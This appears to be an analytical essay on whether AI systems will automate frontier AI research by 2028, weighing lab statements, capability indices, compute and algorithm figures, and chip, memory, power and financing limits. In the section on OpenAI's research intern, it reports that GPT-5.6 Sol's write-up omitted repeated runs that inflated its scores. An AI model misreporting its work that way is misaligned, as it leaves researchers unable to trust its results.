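DeepMind tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. The later rate is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only around six months of data after April, a real 30% speed-up could easily look like noise, so the result is better evidence against a dramatic speed-up than against a modest one.

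The lack of a clearer change in DeepMind's index is still a serious problem for anyone who treats the share of code written by AI as a measure of progress. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share of new code across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the fall of 2025, and then to 75%. Google also completed a complicated code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier. If writing code had been the main limit on DeepMind's models, the index should have shown a clearer change.

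Agents were becoming more independent, though from a low base. The share of code changes that DeepMind's staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If this share kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 95% in the summer of 2028, shortly before Clark's deadline. If it kept rising by the same number of points a month, it would get there about six years later. Two observations aren't enough to determine which is more likely, and neither extrapolation covers decisions about what to research.

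### Kavukcuoglu's contrary account

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August, was more enthusiastic in a Financial Times interview at the end of November, which Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo* reproduces in Spanish. He attributed the company's recent jump in capabilities and faster model releases to advances in recursive self-improvement, and added that Google would never entirely give up human oversight.

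Much of the conflict disappears once we ask what he meant. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* describes AI systems helping to develop future models, which is far short of developing them without people. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, drew the same distinction in an October interview with Alex Kantrowitz for Big Technology, published as *Sundar Pichai*. He accepted that self-improvement had been a critical contributor to Argon but said that Google was "pretty far from the end state". He described agents working alongside researchers on various parts of model development.

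AI can also contribute heavily to research without speeding up progress. As a field uses up its easier ideas, a company needs increasing research effort to keep improving at the same rate. If DeepMind would have needed twice as many researchers to stay on its old trend, and AI did the work of the additional ones, Kavukcuoglu could truthfully call AI a major factor in the gains even though the index kept rising in a straight line. This would still make Clark's milestone more likely, since AI would be doing a growing share of the work, but it would not be evidence of an accelerating loop.

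The timing also differs. The October report came out with Argon, but Kavukcuoglu was also talking about later models, including Neon, which Google released in November. Pichai said developers had reached "a steep point of inflection" when Google gave them Argon. DeepMind might therefore have begun to speed up after it collected its data, and another six months of the same index would help show whether it had.

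But in the same interview, Kavukcuoglu also credited investments that the company had identified as necessary six or seven months earlier. The October report likewise attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment. When a company spends more on chips and gives its researchers better agents at the same time, it can't easily say how much each contributed.

Vihan Jain, who leads the company's work on self-improvement, wrote that a post-training team had begun asking for an allowance of Argon instead of raw chips, iXBT reports. If so, that team thought it would gain more from extra AI labour than from extra compute for experiments, which bears on whether more labour can replace scarce experiments. This is only one team, and Jain was promoting the model, but a company could keep systematic records of such requests to learn which resource its researchers find scarcer.

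### Kaplan's figures on compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a different kind of evidence on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

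Kaplan objected that models can become much more capable while their pretraining loss barely changes. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
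| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o1 and o3, but they scored higher because of large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same loss (error in predicting text), but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders have usually overestimated these totals. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

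His figures weaken one form of the compute objection. If better methods have produced most of the recent gains, progress can continue after a company can no longer enlarge its training runs. Cheaper runs also bring Clark's milestone closer, since a company would risk less money by letting an AI system manage one. And if training runs are smaller than outsiders thought, the same research compute allows more of the near-frontier tests that Whitfill and Wu counted, which might ease the shortage of realistic experiments.

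But people found these algorithms by testing ideas on chips, so compute can remain important to research even if a finished model needs less of it. We would expect small final training runs from a company that uses most of its chips for experiments, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2024. The objection then applies to experiment compute instead of training compute, and we can't tell from Kaplan's figures how quickly Anthropic would improve if its experiment compute stopped growing. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, so the capability scores reflect both better methods and additional training.

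These gains also don't show what AI can do as a researcher. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its first coding agent, so the ten-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet happened before agents were writing much of Anthropic's code. Human researchers can evidently make fast algorithmic progress, so anyone who credits AI with more recent progress has to compare it with what people managed before.

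### OpenAI's research intern

In a 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). That date is nine months before Clark's deadline. The company's nearer goal was an automated research intern by September 2026.

Whether OpenAI met this goal depends on what one expects of an intern, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller Luna model from a loosely worded prompt, which is more responsibility than most interns get. But Sol did poorly when Epoch AI asked it to invent a training method, and its write-up left out the repeated runs that had inflated its scores. OpenAI seems to have had systems that could do much of an intern's work, but its researchers would still have been unwise to accept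 the results without checking them.

Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who took part in a Gladstone AI survey expect faster progress than DeepMind's record suggests. They expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months of the survey, which was published in October, iXBT reports. They may have seen unreleased models that justify this forecast. They may also be judging the pace of the whole process by how much faster their own work has become, as Anthropic's employees probably did in the March poll.

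### What companies leave out

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic kept the right to remove anything confidential. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. This reason is plausible, and it means that companies have the strongest motive to hide the best evidence about the loop. Even with access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret much of what they saw.

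Companies have financial reasons to describe their progress as self-improvement. According to The Next Web, Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said self-improvement was becoming "a key component of the AI investment thesis" and admitted that current revenue doesn't support the industry's spending. Kavukcuoglu had good reason to tell the Financial Times that the spending was working, because in the month before his interview, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after investors questioned its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026.

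A safety report creates different incentives, because finding a large acceleration would have invited demands for stronger safeguards and perhaps a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that DeepMind's assessment of research automation is new and relies on overall judgment. He thinks this kind of assessment works only at a company with a strong safety culture, though he has found the leading companies' practical decisions reasonable so far. He also found that DeepMind chose the Argon report's comparisons with older models so that Argon always came out ahead. None of this shows that DeepMind's main finding is wrong, and the finding is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for the company's sales pitch.

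Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a harsher complaint about Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment work. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date, so outsiders can't check the delay. The essay accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. For the same reason, prospectuses may be a better source than blog posts on the pace of AI development.

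In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and his co-authors asked companies for the figures that would help most and that they could share without giving away their methods. Two days later, in September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers some of the same ground. It gives a snapshot of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its compute. The table compares the economists' main requests with what companies have begun to publish.

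| Figure the economists want | What it would help to settle | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies | How much AI has to help researchers before progress accelerates by itself | Kaplan's loss curve, and his upper limit on the training compute of most 2026 Claude models |
| Shares of research spending on people, data, experiment compute and running AI for research | Which input is scarce, and how large the AI workforce is | Anthropic's division of its compute |
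| Direct measures of what models contribute, such as the share of technical advances they produce | Whether AI is taking over research judgment as well as engineering | Anthropic's measure of AI-led research, and DeepMind's share of changes left to agents |

Loss can show how efficiency is changing only if a company also reports the compute used to train each model, since a model may predict text better because of a better method or a larger training run. Counting AI's technical advances would be harder. One new training method may matter more than a hundred small efficiency improvements, and a company would have to decide how much credit for an advance goes to the person who suggested the problem.

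A new rule at Anthropic offers another way to measure AI's contribution. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Researchers will have to keep using the previous model, so Anthropic could compare their progress in those two weeks with their progress afterwards. Two weeks is too short to reveal much about the quality of the next model. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, which would be more informative, particularly if randomly chosen teams got the new model earlier than others.

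## Chips, power, money and training time

A company whose AI systems did all the research would still have to buy chips for them and wait for training runs to finish. Arun Rao thinks this would keep the loop of AI building its successors from running at the speed of software. In *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, he lists what each frontier model depends on: chips, the factories and lithography machines that make them, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging, networking, power, cooling and data centres. If each generation needs more of all these, the scarcest one limits how fast the loop can go. Someone also has to allocate the chips, schedule the run, deal with failed hardware and pay hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

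The objection is strongest if each successor needs much more hardware than the last. If a company can train the next model on chips it already has, it only has to wait for the training run to finish. Human repairs don't seem to count against Clark's milestone, since a technician who replaces a dead chip isn't doing research.

### From chip factory to training run

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. TSMC joins the two in a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates how long these steps take, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives the current wait for chipmaking tools. The factory date comes from TSMC's October results call, which 张 (2026) covers in *台积电法说会*. Installation times are from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and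 construction times are from its *AI data centers*.

| Step | Recent timing |
|---|---|
| Adding a chip factory | TSMC's extra 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, announced in October 2026, is due to start production in the first half of 2028 |
| Getting the tools for it | Up to 8 months, compared with 3 to 6 before |
| Making logic dies | About 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| Packaging them with memory | About 8 weeks before the chip ships |
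| Installing the chips | A few weeks to 3 months |
| Building the data centre | Under 2 years for the largest, alongside the other steps |
| Training the model | 8 weeks for Reflection's Beam |

Logic dies that TSMC makes today could therefore finish training a model in about 28 to 37 weeks, not counting post-training and tests. Dies from the new Tainan plant couldn't do so until sometime between July 2028 and March 2029. The hardware for any model that meets Clark's deadline will come mostly from factories already running or nearly finished, such as TSMC's second plant in Arizona, which should start production in the third quarter of 2027.

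The tightest constraint on AI chip supply has shifted from packaging and memory to advanced logic dies. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI companies could have got more logic by outbidding phone makers, but other buyers now hold a smaller share of that capacity. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that AI will use 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, as 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

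Packaging capacity is still short but growing quickly. Industry estimates put TSMC's capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. More packaging won't help much without memory to put in the packages, and memory now looks like the scarcest part. SK hynix (2026), a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026), the company says its output is effectively sold out through 2029. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that customers want more than twice what SK hynix can supply.

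Prices support SK hynix's claim of a shortage, though a seller has good reason to talk one up. Its operating margin in the third quarter was 80%. TSMC, which has almost no rivals in advanced logic, had a margin of 58.7%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

Memory output can still grow even when it is "sold out". Buyers without a contract will struggle to get any, but SK hynix's 14 long-term customers include the leading cloud providers, which supply the frontier companies. Some of SK hynix's customers are also moving from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of 8 so that they can build more chips from a limited supply.

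Rao mentions a rumour that Google's chip team could not get enough memory. TrendForce, a market research firm, said in April that Google and others had failed to reserve key components in time, while Nvidia had booked early (UDN, *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*). Yet the total computing power of Google chips shipped through its partner Broadcom then doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Shortages can evidently coexist with very fast growth, so the growth rate is a better test of Rao's argument than the existence of shortages.

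### How fast the supply is growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The two and a half years from mid-2026 to the end of 2028 make the difference between these rates large:

- at 2.5-fold a year, quarterly sales rise by 2.5 to the power of 2.5, or about 10-fold
- at sixfold a year, they rise by 6 to the power of 2.5, or about 88-fold

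A return to the 2023 surge would therefore add roughly nine times as much new computing power per quarter by Clark's deadline as the current trend would. But even the current trend means a tenfold rise. Growth might also pick up, since the data do not yet include any sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. However, the data count chips sold, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that delivered chips may take additional time to come online.

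The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on how much memory a chip has and how quickly chips can exchange data, and newer chips are much better on both counts. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow, but if it continued at the same pace, agent capacity would rise about 45-fold by the end of 2028. AI companies would then have many more artificial researchers for each experiment they could run, so it would matter even more how easily labour can substitute for compute.

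Demand for agents is growing even faster. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. No supply chain can keep up with that for long. If agents used 1% of a company's chips, they would need 64% of today's total after six more doublings. The company would then have to take chips from its experiments or its customers, or limit its researchers' use of agents.

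A company can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's supply instead grows 2.6-fold a year, a more recent figure, they would have about 73% by the end of 2028. Either way, limited supply would mostly constrain them at or after Clark's deadline, though competition from other AI companies for the same chips could bring this forward.

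### What slower growth would do to Clark's trends

Chip supply could affect Clark's forecast even though the milestone needs only one successor. The trends he extrapolates developed while companies were multiplying their compute, and they may slow if compute growth slows.

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow the growth of models' time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithms improve only through experiments on chips. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so under these assumptions the two growth rates are proportional, and halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

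To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Algorithms stay nearly the same within a family, so the theory predicts a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The results were close to a straight line, levelling off slightly at the top. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive, and a straight line here can't show that better algorithms depend on compute alone.

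They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model with a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, roughly the time horizon a model might need to complete 12-hour tasks reliably.

These dates already look too late, because they are based on a doubling time of seven months and Anthropic has since reported about four. But the rule behind them may still be useful. Suppose a company's compute has been growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, and slows to the 2.5-fold rate of global chip sales. Under the rule, a four-month doubling time becomes about six months. Going from 12 hours to 160 then takes about 23 months instead of 15. Starting from early 2026, the model arrives around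 the beginning of 2028 instead of the middle of 2027. That delay uses up much of Clark's margin, but the model still meets his deadline.

The contributor who compared automated research to a build system expects the rapid growth in compute since 2022 to end soon, and expects hardware to mostly stop limiting the size of models by about 2028 to 2030. The contributor worries that if AI systems can barely come up with new research ideas by then, further hardware growth can't be relied on to improve them on a predictable schedule. A slowdown would therefore hurt Clark's forecast most if the models were still falling short in 2028.

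### Power and local opposition

For now, power seems less scarce than chips. SK hynix expects cloud companies to more than double their secured electrical capacity in 2027, while their capital spending rises by over 60%. TSMC says it considers power supplies and customers' finances when planning its factories, and it sent a team to check conditions in the United States. It still found more demand than it could meet. Both companies want to reassure investors, but they would also lose a lot by building factories for chips that customers couldn't power.

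Growth in the largest single computing sites may slow. The record for computing power at one site doubled every seven months from August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which counts in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed). The planned sites on Epoch's list would raise the record from 1.1 million in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. That is 3.4-fold growth in 18 months, compared with nearly sixfold on the old trend. Developers could still announce a larger site, but they would have to start soon.

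Some people who live near data centres will try to stop them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on utility bills that people blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found little sign that AI decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. But local votes are the ones that can block a site. A large data centre takes up to two years to build, so one that opponents stop in 2027 might not have opened until 2028 or 2029. Local opposition therefore threatens growth more after Clark's deadline than before it, unless it also halts sites already under construction.

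### Paying for the run and paying for the growth

The cost of one training run is easy to estimate roughly. Kaplan put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used for training, and a reasonable guess is that a real run achieves 40% of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost around $210 million at $3 an hour. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, then the largest run it knew of, at about five times as many operations, which would cost roughly $1 billion on the same assumptions.

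These figures agree with Rao's, but they are small compared with what the companies now spend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A $210 million run is about 2% of that, so the company could afford to let an AI system try three times. Most of the money goes to serving customers and running experiments. An AI system would also need many experiments before it was ready for a final run, but a company that can pay for its current research can pay for one successor.

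Paying for growth is much harder. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its revenue covered a little under half its costs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute alone in 2026, which is more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors and lenders have to make up the difference. Third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, which helps to persuade them. But Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that annualised revenue had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

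So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for those that Anthropic will use, under a plan Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that sum if Anthropic stops paying. Investors in the main protected portion accepted 5.75% interest, while those without the protection wanted 8.5%.

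Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for hardware arriving by 2027, since lenders have already committed the money and will release it as the chips are delivered. The conclusion is less convincing for later years. Guarantees from Broadcom and Google make the loans safer because both companies have other income, but both also profit from the AI boom, so a slump would weaken them just when lenders needed them. Epoch AI had projected in June that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, leaving them more dependent on borrowing.

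Companies that rent out AI chips already see money as their main problem. The Information called capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from three of these companies. It cited Nvidia's Jensen Huang for a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, which helps explain why. These companies are smaller than Google or Amazon and have to borrow more of what they spend, so they would notice a shortage of capital first. Memory makers' order books suggest that the largest buyers still have more money than they can spend on chips.

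### How many generations fit before 2029

The time between model versions can be much shorter than the time needed to build a new frontier model. METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and Epoch AI had results for GPT-6 Astra by mid-September and for GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, which is a new version every two or three months. But a company can produce a new version by giving an existing model more post-training, and can work on several versions at once. A new frontier model needs research, a long initial training run, post-training and safety tests, and in a strict loop each generation has to be finished before it can start building the next.

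Clark's deadline is about 25 months after early December 2026. The table shows how many complete generations fit into that time, and how many could follow the milestone if it came at the end of 2027.

| Months per generation | Generations by the end of 2028 | Generations during 2028 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 |

Safety rules could lengthen the time between model generations. If Congress adopted Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help with capability research, a six-month cycle would become eight or nine months, and only two or three generations would fit before the forecast's deadline instead of four.

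The length of the training run also limits how far a loop can speed up. In the invented sequence of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, the fourth pass is shorter than Beam's eight weeks of training. Companies can change this limit because they choose how long to train. On paper, a site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents could do 10^26 operations in under three days. Companies have mostly used extra chips to train bigger models, but a company in a hurry could use them to finish sooner.

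Training time could not fall to three days, though. Each step of training starts from the result of the one before, so extra chips help less and less. Reinforcement learning adds another wait, because a model has to finish a task before it can learn from its score. If each practice task takes a day and the model needs 50 rounds in sequence (both numbers are invented), the training takes 50 days however many chips the company has. This wait could get longer as developers train models on longer tasks, unless the models also learn to work faster.

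### What AI could do about the shortage

The quickest way around a shortage of chips is to use them more efficiently. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, the rate in Cunningham's calibration, they will be about 16 times as efficient by the end of 2028 as in mid-2026. That gain is larger than the tenfold rise in quarterly chip sales and requires no new factories. But algorithms might not keep improving at that rate if the stock of chips stays fixed.

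AI could also help design better chips, which would matter a great deal in the long run because progress in hardware research has a strong effect in economic models. Rao doubts that AI can do the design work well. He cites RealBench, a test in which models that do well on simple chip-design problems fail on realistic ones, and HardSecBench, in which designs that work as specified can still contain security flaws. AI has been improving quickly on such tests, so these weaknesses may not be an obstacle for long.

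The manufacturing delay is harder to avoid. TrendForce says companies settled most of today's 3-nanometre designs one to three years in advance. A chip that an AI system began designing at the start of 2027 might therefore reach data centres between 2028 and 2030. AI might help sooner by finding faults in production or shortening the tests of finished chips, which could take up to seven times as long for Nvidia's Rubin. But SK hynix warns that more investment and factories do not automatically increase supply, because advanced memory takes more resources to make and finer manufacturing processes now add less output than they used to.

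These limits don't prevent AI from automating engineering, and Clark's milestone remains possible on chips that companies already have. Beam trained on at most about 10,500 chips. Even if each did the work of three H100s, together they would have less than 3% of the computing power of a site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Beam is not a frontier model, but the cost estimates for Anthropic's models lead to much the same conclusion. Hardware limits threaten Clark's 60% estimate mainly by slowing the trends he relies on.

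Rao's argument is much stronger against a loop that keeps speeding up. Better algorithms could drive such a loop for a while, but if each generation needed more chips, the loop would soon be limited by memory production and by construction projects that take two years. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading companies have taken most of the world's supply, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to keep those companies' compute growing fourfold. Spending would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027, already almost 1% of the world's annual output, to over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

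Of the four claims, economic transformation is the most exposed to these constraints. It requires training better models and having enough chips and power to run them for most of the world's businesses. It would also have to start generating revenue to pay for that hardware before most of it was built.
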